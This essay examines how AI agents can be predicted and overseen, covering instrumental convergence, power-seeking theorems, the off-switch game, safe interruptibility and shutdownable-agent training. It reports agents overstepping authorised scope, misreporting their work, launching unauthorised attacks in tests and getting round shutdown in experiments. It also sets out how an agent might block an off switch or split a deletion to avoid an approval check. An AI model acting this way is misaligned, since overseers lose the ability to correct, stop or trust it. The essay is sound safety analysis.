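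*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) counts a run as a clean success if the agent completes its task without unauthorized tool use. Eight models each tried 648 tasks four times. For 86% of the tasks, at least one of up to 32 attempts was a clean success, but the average rate per task was 34%. The gap resembles the difference between valuing a later choice at its maximum and valuing it at its average. A permitted way of finishing usually existed and some agent found it, but a developer who counted on an agent finding it would be wrong about two times in three. The other 66% includes runs in which the agent failed to complete the task, so it doesn't measure how often agents used tools without authorization. In 35 tasks, agents sometimes finished, but never without unauthorized tool use.

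### A release that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model sometimes went beyond its task without checking back and in some tests misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would rely on outside tools when doing so was unsafe.

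The decision is mixed evidence of how well developers can foresee an agent's later choices. OpenAI found the problem before release by running the model and watching what it did. But it had already planned to release the model, and according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it still had to investigate why the model had got worse in this respect. It evidently hadn't predicted the change from how it trained the model.

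The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was hard to make a model persistent while keeping it within its limits. The coding agent likewise should press on after a false alarm but not after a real failure. The press reports don't include how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its limits, so people outside OpenAI can't use them to work out how reliable it would have been.

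The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks, with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. The model carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. It may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that no rule expressly forbade it. A developer who had asked the model beforehand what the rules allowed could have received a correct answer and still wrongly predicted what it would do.

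## Predicting an agent whose desires are unknown

OpenAI could run GPT-6.1 Astra and watch what it did, but an observer who has no record of an agent and doesn't know what it wants has to predict its first step from its options alone. This can still be possible, because some steps serve many different ends. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves, keep their desires and acquire resources, whatever those desires are. Nick Bostrom later called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi will get more of them if it stays switched on, goes on wanting digits and acquires more computers. These steps seem to help agents with almost any other aim too.

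Gallow objects that Bostrom conflates two claims, that resources would help with most aims an agent might have and that the agent would pursue them. An agent may not pursue resources that would help it, because doing so could mean giving up something it values more. A billion dollars would help Gallow, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time more. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and raises doubts about whether the existing accounts support his conclusion.

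### Desires drawn at random

Bostrom also holds that an agent of any intelligence could want anything at all. Gallow therefore treats an agent's desires as a random draw and asks which options they are likely to favour. A world, in his model, is a complete way for history to go, and D(W) is how much the agent values world W. The decisions are "grand world" in his sense, so each world includes which option the agent took, and the agent may care about that as well as about the results. An option's expected utility is

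```
EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) · D(W)
```

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W on the supposition that the agent chooses A. The observer makes three assumptions about D:

- The expected value of D is the same number, μ, for every world.
- Each world is as likely to be worth μ + x to the agent as μ − x.
- Learning how much the agent values one world reveals nothing about how much it values another.

Under these assumptions, the agent is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, whatever A and B are. Any desires that favour A have an equally likely counterpart that favours B. We get the counterpart by reflecting the desires around μ, so that a world worth μ + 3 becomes worth μ − 3. This also reflects the expected utility of each option, which reverses the agent's preference. The same argument applies to whole plans, so the agent is as likely to prefer seizing a power station to dancing the Macarena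 as the other way round.

With three or more options, an even chance in every pair doesn't give each option the same chance of coming first. Suppose that the values of the worlds are independent draws from one normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The observer's estimate of EU(A) then has a standard deviation of

```
σ × √( Σ P_A(W)² )
```

This is largest when A leads to one world for certain. An option with many possible outcomes averages over many desires, and the good and bad ones partly cancel out. For three options, with σ at 1:

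| Option | Standard deviation | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 1 | 38% |
| Two equally likely outcomes | 0.71 | 33% |
| Four equally likely outcomes | 0.5 | 29% |

Gallow's illustration has the same percentages. Leaving less to chance makes an option slightly more likely to come first. The certain option is also the most likely to come last, because its value can be extreme in either direction. Even without assuming a bell curve, Gallow proves that each of n options has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of coming first, which is 25% for three options.

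The bound depends on the agent being able to care how it gets an outcome. If it cared only about the outcome and could have any of four prizes for certain, it could never prefer a lottery over the four to every one of them. In a grand-world decision, an agent that likes surprises could prefer the lottery.

### Take or Wait

In Take or Wait, Gallow's first case about a bias towards later choices, an agent is offered one prize a day. It can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are n prizes and the agent must take the last one if it gets that far. Suppose also that its values for the prizes are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so there are no ties.

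A sophisticated agent reasons back from the end. On the second-last day, it would take the better of the two remaining prizes. The day before, it would take the best of three, and so on. On the first day, waiting is therefore worth as much as the best of the other n − 1 prizes, and the agent takes the first prize only if it is the best of all. Each prize is equally likely to be the best, so

```
P(take the first prize) = 1/n
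```

With ten prizes the agent waits 90% of the time, although the first prize has an even chance against any other single prize.

A resolute agent compares n plans, each certain to end in a different prize. Only one plan begins with taking the first prize, so the probability of taking it is again 1/n.

The agent waits this often only because it trusts its later self to choose well. If it expected that self to pick one of the remaining prizes at random, it would value waiting at the average of their values. The mirror argument would then apply to the choice between taking the first prize and waiting, and the chance of taking the first prize would rise to one half, however many prizes there were. An observer therefore needs some idea of how well the agent expects to choose later in order to predict that it will keep its options open.

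### Russian roulette

Keeping options open often means staying alive, but Gallow describes a case where the two conflict. An agent can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again.

If the game allows only one round, there are two plans, and the agent is as likely to play as not. If it allows two rounds, there are three plans, and two of them begin by playing. With normally distributed desires, the chance that the agent plays at the start is then about 64%. As the number of rounds grows, this chance levels off at about three quarters, since the agent is less and less likely to reach the later rounds. When there is more than one round, the agent is more likely to play than not because playing leads to more choices, even though it is also the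 only way the agent can die.

An observer should expect a resolute agent and a sophisticated one to play equally often, 64% of the time in the two-round game. Gallow expects the resolute agent to play more often, which seems to follow from his stipulation that it is equally likely to choose any plan. That would make it play two thirds of the time. But the longer plans leave more to chance, so each is a little less likely to rank first. Working backwards picks the same plan as comparing all the plans at once, because the agents' desires don't change and, unlike in Pay for Ignorance, nobody has predicted their choices.

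In Gallow's model, death is one possible outcome among others, and the observer knows nothing about how the agent values it. The result may look absurd because most agents we can imagine would rather live. The agent in this case also has no further choices to make after taking the safe option. When death would end the agent's choices and safety would leave it more to make, the calculation from Take or Wait favours survival. Bostrom can reply that most real situations are like that, but his argument then depends on a claim about situations as well as one about rationality.

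### Keeping one's desires

Gallow does find support for one item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires or adopt new ones, and will afterwards choose between a and b. The new desires would make it choose a. A sophisticated agent compares

```
change:  D(changed, a)
keep:    the larger of D(kept, a) and D(kept, b)
```

Gallow says only that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. The exact probability is 2/3 if the values of the four possible worlds are drawn independently from one continuous distribution. The changed agent would never choose b, so the world in which the agent changes and gets b can be ignored. Each of the other three worlds is equally likely to be the best, and the agent keeps its desires in two of them. With m options at the later node, the probability is m/(m + 1), or about 91% for ten options.

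For a resolute agent, the bias disappears if it can make its changed self carry out the original plan. It can then reach all four worlds, two by keeping its desires and two by changing them, so it keeps its desires half the time. But even the television viewer's resolution may fail during a coffee break, and this agent's resolution would have to withstand a deliberate and lasting change of desires.

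The result doesn't hold for every agent. Gallow describes an agent whose only desire is to press a button that will change its desires, and this agent presses the button.

Helena Ward and Jen Semler's *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) challenges Omohundro and Bostrom's reason for expecting agents to keep their goals. It argues that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to goals it has, so an agent that has dropped a goal is no longer required to pursue it. This is close to one reading of the requirement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses. On that reading, someone who intends an end but not the necessary means can become consistent by intending the means or by giving up the end.

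In the comments on the LessWrong post of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic objects using a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and leave the wall unfinished. The paper implies that she makes no mistake by ignoring the button, since she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. The critic replies that she makes a mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and is turning down something she needs to get it.

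The paper anticipates this objection. It holds that a goal is a special kind of means, because giving it up can never make an agent fail at a goal it still has. The critic's answer is that irrationality consists in not taking the means, whether or not the agent still has the goal when the failure comes. That seems right for an agent that judges the whole future by its present desires. Another commenter distinguishes two kinds of agent, where V₀ stands for the agent's desires today, V₁ for its desires tomorrow, and s₀, s₁ and so on for what happens each day:

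```
judging every day by today's desires:          V₀(s₀) + V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …
judging each day by the desires it then has:   V₀(s₀) + V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …
```

An agent of the first kind presses Marian's button, while an agent of the second kind would want to switch to whatever desires were easiest to satisfy. Gallow's agents are of the first kind because D ranks whole histories, including those in which the agent's desires change, so the 2/3 figure is still correct.

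In reply, the co-author who posted the paper narrows its claim. Keeping a goal is usually useful and can be rational, but it isn't rationally required, and the paper doesn't predict what agents will do. The commenter thinks developers are likely to build agents that judge the future by their present desires, since people roughly do this and current AI systems seem to as well. The co-author finds this plausible but points out that it depends on what AI systems turn out to be like, whereas Bostrom's thesis was supposed to cover even a completely alien mind.

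### Theorems about power

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their model, in which an agent moves between situations and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a situation s as

```
Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]
```

- R(s) is the reward for being in s.
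- V*(s) is the most the agent can collect from s onwards, including R(s), with each later step discounted by γ.
- The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have.

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets just for being in state s, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each situation's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the agent is switched off and stays off, it collects one reward forever, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. If it is in a hallway and can walk into either of two rooms and stay there, it can choose the larger of two rewards, so its power is 2/3.

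Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, one situation has at least as much power as another if the futures open from it include a relabelled copy of the futures open from the other. They count reward functions by shuffling the same rewards among the outcomes. For example, there are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the switched-off state and the two rooms. The switched-off state gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, a room gets the 3, so a sufficiently patient agent does best to stay on and walk there. This is Take or Wait with three prizes and shuffled rewards instead of random draws. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

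That last step is the hardest to establish. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that agents would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it, which a catastrophe would require. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow adds that a plan to eliminate humanity may leave much to chance, since it depends on how people respond, and that a world without other agents may offer fewer choices. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

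A reader of Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* thinks his model misses the main reason to expect agents to seek power. The mirror argument compares two complete plans, but an observer wants to know which first step most of the best plans share. Almost all of them might begin with "improve technology", even though in any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. Gallow replies that more plans may begin with a step that brings power, but those plans may leave more to chance, and he doesn't know which tendency would be stronger.

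The reader then removes both tendencies by supposing that nothing is uncertain and that technology makes each action more effective without adding new actions. Whether the agent still favors technology depends on Gallow's assumption that its values for different worlds are independent, which other readers of the draft also question. For example, an agent might be able to reach two nearly identical worlds without a tool and two very different ones with it. If all four values are independent, the agent picks up the tool half the time. If it values the two similar worlds equally, only three values are independent, and it picks up the tool two thirds of the time. Real agents probably value similar worlds similarly, so Gallow's model seems to understate the appeal of control.

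Thorstad makes the same point against Turner and colleagues by replacing the switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that, for most reward functions, going there is at least as good as entering either room. Either this gives developers a very easy way to keep agents out of trouble, or the agent will see that the states in Dreamland are much alike. If it does see this, an observer can't predict its behaviour by counting states. This is a good objection to the simple count, and it also applies to Take or Wait if the prizes are all alike. It is weaker against an argument that counts only futures the agent finds different, although such an argument requires some knowledge of what the agent wants.

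### Whether trained desires resemble random ones

One might expect an agent trained for a task to be more likely to want to do that task than an agent with random desires. Gallow calls this a fair concern but sets it aside, granting Bostrom that desires nobody has carefully designed are like a random draw. A reader of his draft goes further, saying that the only distribution over goals that isn't arbitrary is the one that actual training produces. Another reader doubts that the model matches reality. Gallow replies that he chose the most natural distribution he could think of, given Bostrom's premise that an agent could want anything, and that if it is the wrong one, he would like to hear which is right. His choice is fair in an argument against Bostrom, but it limits what someone observing a real system can learn from the results.

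Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a similar complaint about the theorems, which assume almost nothing about an agent's designers. Shuffling an agent's rewards shows what it would do with other desires, but not how easily it could have had them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers makes him a robber, but he doesn't think he avoided being one by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shufflings that make him a criminal, but he is no more dangerous than before. A 2023 follow-up by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar concerns trained agents, but Thorstad counts it among the results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which don't establish that agents seek power.

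Suppose a developer trains an agent to want the first of ten prizes in Take or Wait and is 90% sure that the training worked. If failed training left the agent with random desires, the agent would take the first prize with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91%, compared with 10% for an agent about which the developer knew nothing. But training failures aren't random. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Someone who knew how the agent was trained could have guessed at that mistake, but not by treating every possible desire as equally likely.

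Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems train on more varied material. When he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The refusal is some evidence that the model understands what people want. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do, because in the UK's simulated attacks GPT-6 Astra sometimes took actions it recognised were outside its permitted scope.

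## Designing points at which people can stop or correct an agent

People who can't reliably predict an agent can still try to keep the power to stop it. An off switch or a request for approval adds a choice node where a person decides instead of the agent. An agent that plans ahead will include that node in its decision tree. It may then leave the switch alone, avoid situations where someone might use it, or disable it.

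### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a small version of this problem. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action to a human and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is.

Suppose a coding agent is deciding whether to delete some old files. With probability 0.6 they are clutter, and deleting them is worth 10. With probability 0.4 somebody needs them, and deleting them is worth −10. The human knows whether anyone needs them.

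```
□ agent
├── delete at once ── ○ clutter 10 (0.6), needed −10 (0.4)
├── switch itself off ............................... 0
└── ask ── ○ ─┬─ clutter (0.6) ── □ human ─┬─ allow .. 10
              │                            └─ stop .... 0
              └─ needed (0.4) ─── □ human ─┬─ allow . −10

└─ stop .... 0
```

The human chooses last. She allows the deletion if the files are clutter and stops it if somebody needs them, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deleting the files immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0, so the agent asks.

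Her answer helps the agent in the same way the forecast helped the walker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This result relies on her choice depending on what the action is worth. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the agent would do better to delete the files at once.

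People also make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever kind of files they are, then

```
asking = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e
```

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the agent would be wrong to delete the files. In general, when the gain from a good outcome equals the loss from a bad one, an agent that leans towards acting should ask anyone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 95% sure that the files are clutter, it should ask only someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

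The human's mistakes give the agent a reason to avoid asking her only if she stops good deletions. If she approves everything, asking is worth 2, the same as acting without asking, so the agent loses nothing by asking, but her review prevents no bad deletions. If she stops every bad deletion but also more than two thirds of the good ones, asking is worth less than 2, and the agent does better by acting without asking.

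If waiting reduces the payoff by c, the agent should ask only if c is less than 4 − 10e. For a human who errs 10% of the time (e = 0.1), this means c must be less than 3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who errs less often when more is at stake. In their formula, someone who misjudges an action worth 10 about 12% of the time will misjudge one worth 1 about 45% of the time, so asking her about low-stakes actions would tell the agent very little.

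### When the agent no longer asks

The calculation uses the agent's own estimate of e, which may be wrong. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, so asking is worth 5. If the agent believes she errs half the time, it values asking at 1 and deletes the files. An overconfident agent makes a similar mistake. If it gives the files a 99% chance of being clutter when the true figure is 60%, it values acting at 9.8 and asking at 9.9 − 10e, so it won't ask anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. This seems a realistic worry, because the language models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident about their own work.

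An agent may also stop deferring once it has learned all it can about what the human wants. If it is certain, any chance of human error is enough to make it go ahead. This does harm only if the agent is wrong, but if its designers gave it a mistaken account of how people's choices reflect their wishes, more evidence may only make it surer of a wrong conclusion. The website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites Arbital's entry alongside Ryan Carey's 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is the family of models that includes the off-switch game). *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise notes that a robot has less reason to defer when it is too certain and knows that the human is irrational.

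Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limitation of their game, which is that the human is the only source of information. If the agent could disable the switch, find out for itself whether anybody needs the files and then decide, it would get 6 without relying on her, compared with 6 − 10e for asking.

A designer who responds by making the agent less certain than its evidence warrants may make its proposals worse. Suppose the agent can propose deleting one of two sets of files, the first with a 60% chance of being clutter and the second with a 30% chance. An agent with these estimates proposes the first set, for an expected value of 6. An agent without them is equally likely to propose either set, so its expected value is (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

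*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises what may be the most basic objection, that the game assumes the agent is already trying to do what is best for the human, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

### Interruptions during training

An agent can learn to avoid being shut down without reasoning about shutdown. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. In a simplified version, sorting earns 0.6 and fetching earns 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Fetching then earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the shutdowns may teach the robot to stay inside even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. The aim, as Yudkowsky wrote in *Interruptibility* (2017), is that an interrupted agent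 should not learn to avoid later interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a forced choice of action. When someone presses the button, the robot temporarily follows a different policy, such as standing still. The effect on learning depends on the algorithm. Q-learning counts only the best action, so being outside is still worth 1 and the robot keeps going out. SARSA counts the forced action half the time, so the value of being outside is 0.5 and the robot stays in.

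A small change to SARSA fixes this. After an interruption, the modified algorithm updates its estimate using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced action. The estimated value of being outside then returns to 1.

This works only if the interruption overrides the robot's actions. If the robot experienced the shutdown as an ordinary outdoor event, like a flat battery, Q-learning would also average it in and arrive at 0.5.

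*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the goal as learning, despite interruptions, a policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted the agent again. Q-learning achieves this only if it keeps trying every action in every situation, and a button that always worked could prevent that. In the proof, the button therefore has to fail sometimes, though less and less often. On one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, it could still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant in the schedule makes failures rarer but slows learning.

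An agent that plans around interruptions behaves like SARSA. In another example, each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. One course earns 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but people may interrupt the agent along the way. The other earns 0.9 at every step, for a total of 1.8, without interruptions. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the first course is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes them into account chooses the second.

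These results don't cover every kind of training. Policy-gradient methods adjust an agent's tendencies directly instead of estimating the value of each action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that these methods are not safely interruptible unmodified, though a simple change sometimes makes them so. Developers often train language-model agents with such methods.

### The shutdown problem

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues posed the broader problem of designing corrigible agents, meaning agents that accept correction. Thorstad (2026) lists their requirements in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, it tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. In 2024, Elliott Thornley posed a narrower version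 of the problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser fails the test, as an example shows. Suppose that running on is worth 100 to the agent and shutting down is worth 40:

| What the agent does | Chance of shutdown | Expected utility |
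|---|---|---|
| Blocks the button | 0.1 | 94 |
| Leaves the button alone | 0.5 | 70 |
| Presses the button itself | 1 | 40 |

The agent blocks the button. If the two utilities were swapped, it would press the button. Thornley proved a general version of this result for agents that use backward induction and meet some other conditions. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

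Designers could remove the agent's reason to block the button by making shutdown worth 100 too, so that all three rows are worth 100. But the agent would then have no reason to keep the button working, and it wouldn't mend a broken one if doing so lost it 1 point. The reward must also be exactly right, since the agent still blocks the button at 99 and presses it at 101. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares and colleagues achieved was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

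Thorstad thinks the theorem leaves out the most important part of the situation, which is that someone has asked the agent to shut down. His dog likes to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general and still prefer to shut down once someone asks. The request is evidence that something is wrong. If running on is normally worth 100 and shutting down is worth 40, a request that raises the agent's probability of a disaster worth −1,000 from zero to 10% lowers the expected value of running on to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so shutting down looks better. An agent that respects people's wishes may also dislike ignoring a request.

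This seems right for an agent that shares people's idea of a disaster, but people want an off switch partly in case training has failed to produce such an agent. Thorstad answers that an agent can sometimes fail to do what people want without being so indifferent to them that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is true, and the remaining disagreement is about how badly training is likely to fail.

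He also doubts the evidence from experiments. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The original prompt had told the models to solve the problems, so many of the models may have been following instructions as they understood them.

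### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes to give up the complete preferences that such theorems assume. His agents have preferences between trajectories (whole courses of events up to shutdown) of the same length, but not between trajectories of different lengths. "No preference" here describes how an agent behaves when it can choose the length for certain. It picks a length at random and then does the best it can within that length. These agents can avoid money pumps by refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down.

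In the real world, most actions only change the odds of an early shutdown. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent then compares options by adding up what each would bring for every possible length, and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose it can spend 1 point to make an early shutdown less likely:

| | If the run is short | If the run is long | Chance of a short run | Expected utility | Sum over lengths |
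|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 55 | 110 |
| Spend 1 to delay shutdown | 9 | 99 | 0.1 | 90 | 108 |

An expected-utility maximiser spends the point, since 90 is more than 55. Thornley's agent compares 110 with 108 and does nothing. It acts roughly as a person might if she were certain that she couldn't affect when she would die.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents in this way, and Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger ones. In one of their grid-shaped puzzles, an agent has two moves before shutdown, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets a third move and can reach a coin worth 4. The agent plays the same puzzle many times, and its reward for a coin is

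```
reward = λ^( a − (i − 1)/k ) × c/m
```

- c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose.
- k is the number of possible lengths, and i is the number of the current round.
- a is how often the agent has already chosen this length.
- λ is a constant below 1, such as 0.9.

Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding. The other factor penalises repetition. If the agent chose the long run in both of the first two rounds, another long run earns 0.9 times the basic reward and a short one earns 1.11 times. The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't alternate between short and long runs. Its best policy is to press the button half the time and take the best coin either way.

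On 200 new puzzles, agents trained by two standard methods scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, where 1 means an even split between two lengths and 0 means always choosing the same one. A score of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time. These agents also collected 11% and 18% more of what was available for their chosen length than agents with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected this improvement, and suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training puzzles.

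A longer account of the work on LessWrong, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before the training, Qwen gave the long run a probability of 99.5% and Llama 79%. Afterwards the figures were 49% and 50%. The researchers then used a different kind of question, in which a model could pay to make an early shutdown less likely:

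| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models had not trained on questions of this kind, so the change is encouraging. But Thornley's theory requires an agent never to pay. If Qwen had an independent 30% chance of paying each time, it would have only about a 3% chance of making ten such choices without paying. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its results for every length, so part of what it learned seems to be to avoid that type of option. In an earlier test with a smaller Llama model, the rate of influencing a human overseer to delay shutdown fell from 91% to 47%.

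Thorstad objects that an agent that picks the length of its run at random collects less than an ordinary agent. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, the random agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The measure of usefulness in these experiments can't show this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but they chose the measure because an agent that always took the long run would have the preference they were trying to remove.

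*Corrigibility Transformation* points out that ignoring probabilities also has a drawback, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose the command has arrived and the agent has one chance in 10,000 of continuing to run. Saving its work is worth 10 if it shuts down and 0 if it keeps running, while preparing tomorrow's work is worth 0 if it shuts down and 20 if it keeps running. The agent ignores the odds, compares 10 with 20, and prepares tomorrow's work. The designer can give longer runs a smaller fixed weight, but that weight won't fall when the agent learns that shutdown is nearly certain.

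A commenter on LessWrong asked whether such an agent might create other agents that resist shutdown. The reply was that lacking preferences about length doesn't rule this out, but that exact copies would share the original's indifference, and that people would probably notice because the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing.

### Where approval is worth its cost

A designer can use the arithmetic of the off-switch game to decide which steps need a person's approval. Compared with letting the agent go ahead, a check is worth

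```
b × (1 − e) × L − (1 − b) × e × G − c
```

where b is the chance that the step is bad, L the loss if a bad step goes ahead, G the gain from a good one, e the reviewer's error rate and c the cost of asking. With e at 5% and c at 1, three steps of a coding agent might compare as follows:

| Step | Chance it is bad | Loss if bad | Gain if good | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a test copy | 10% | 1 | 5 | −1.1 |
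| Release a new version | 5% | 60 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Delete the only backup | 2% | 1,000 | 5 | 17.8 |

The most valuable check is on the step where a mistake can't be undone, even though that step is the least likely to be bad. An agent that decided for itself when to ask for approval might skip this check. If it estimated the chance of a mistake at 0.05% instead of 2%, the check would seem to have negative value. Designers therefore have reason to make approval compulsory for irreversible steps. Adding checks elsewhere could do harm if it made the reviewer careless. If she missed half of all bad steps instead of 5%, the check on the backup would lose about half its value.

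Timing matters as much as the choice of step. Take the coding agent that finishes its rewrite after a quarter of failed tests. A reviewer costs nothing to ask, sees whatever evidence has come in and gives the wrong answer 5% of the time:

| Where the reviewer decides | Value of starting |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 72.5 |
| Before the rewrite starts | 72.4 |
| Before the agent finishes, whatever the tests show | 78.6 |
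| Before the agent finishes after a failed test | 79.6 |
| After the new program has replaced the old one | 72.5 |

Approval is best placed just before the step that nobody can undo, when the reviewer has the most evidence and all the options remain. If she is asked before the agent starts, she knows no more than the agent and can only add mistakes. If she is asked after the replacement, she may see that the program is broken but can no longer roll back. If the agent deleted the old program before running the tests, the check would have to come before the deletion. Unlike an automatic rollback, a reviewer can also let the agent finish when the failure is a false alarm.

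Approval points belong where the agent can stop safely, because stopping it partway through a task, such as moving a database, can itself do damage. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites a 2023 proposal by Carey and Everitt that shutdown should cause no harm and that the agent should keep people informed enough to know when to request it.

### Agents that foresee correction

A safely interruptible agent resembles a naive one, because it chooses as if nobody will interrupt it again. It therefore has no reason to avoid interruptions or to prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's maintenance every night, before which an agent should bring its work to a safe state.

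A sophisticated agent includes the reviewer's likely answer in its decision tree. If it trusts her judgment about things it cares about, it will seek her approval and save its work before a planned stop. If it expects her to stop something it will still want to do, it will look for a route without an approval point, perhaps by splitting a large deletion into many small ones that nobody checks. If the correction would change its desires, it has the reason to resist that Gallow describes. A designer can remove some of these incentives by requiring the same check on every route to an irreversible step.

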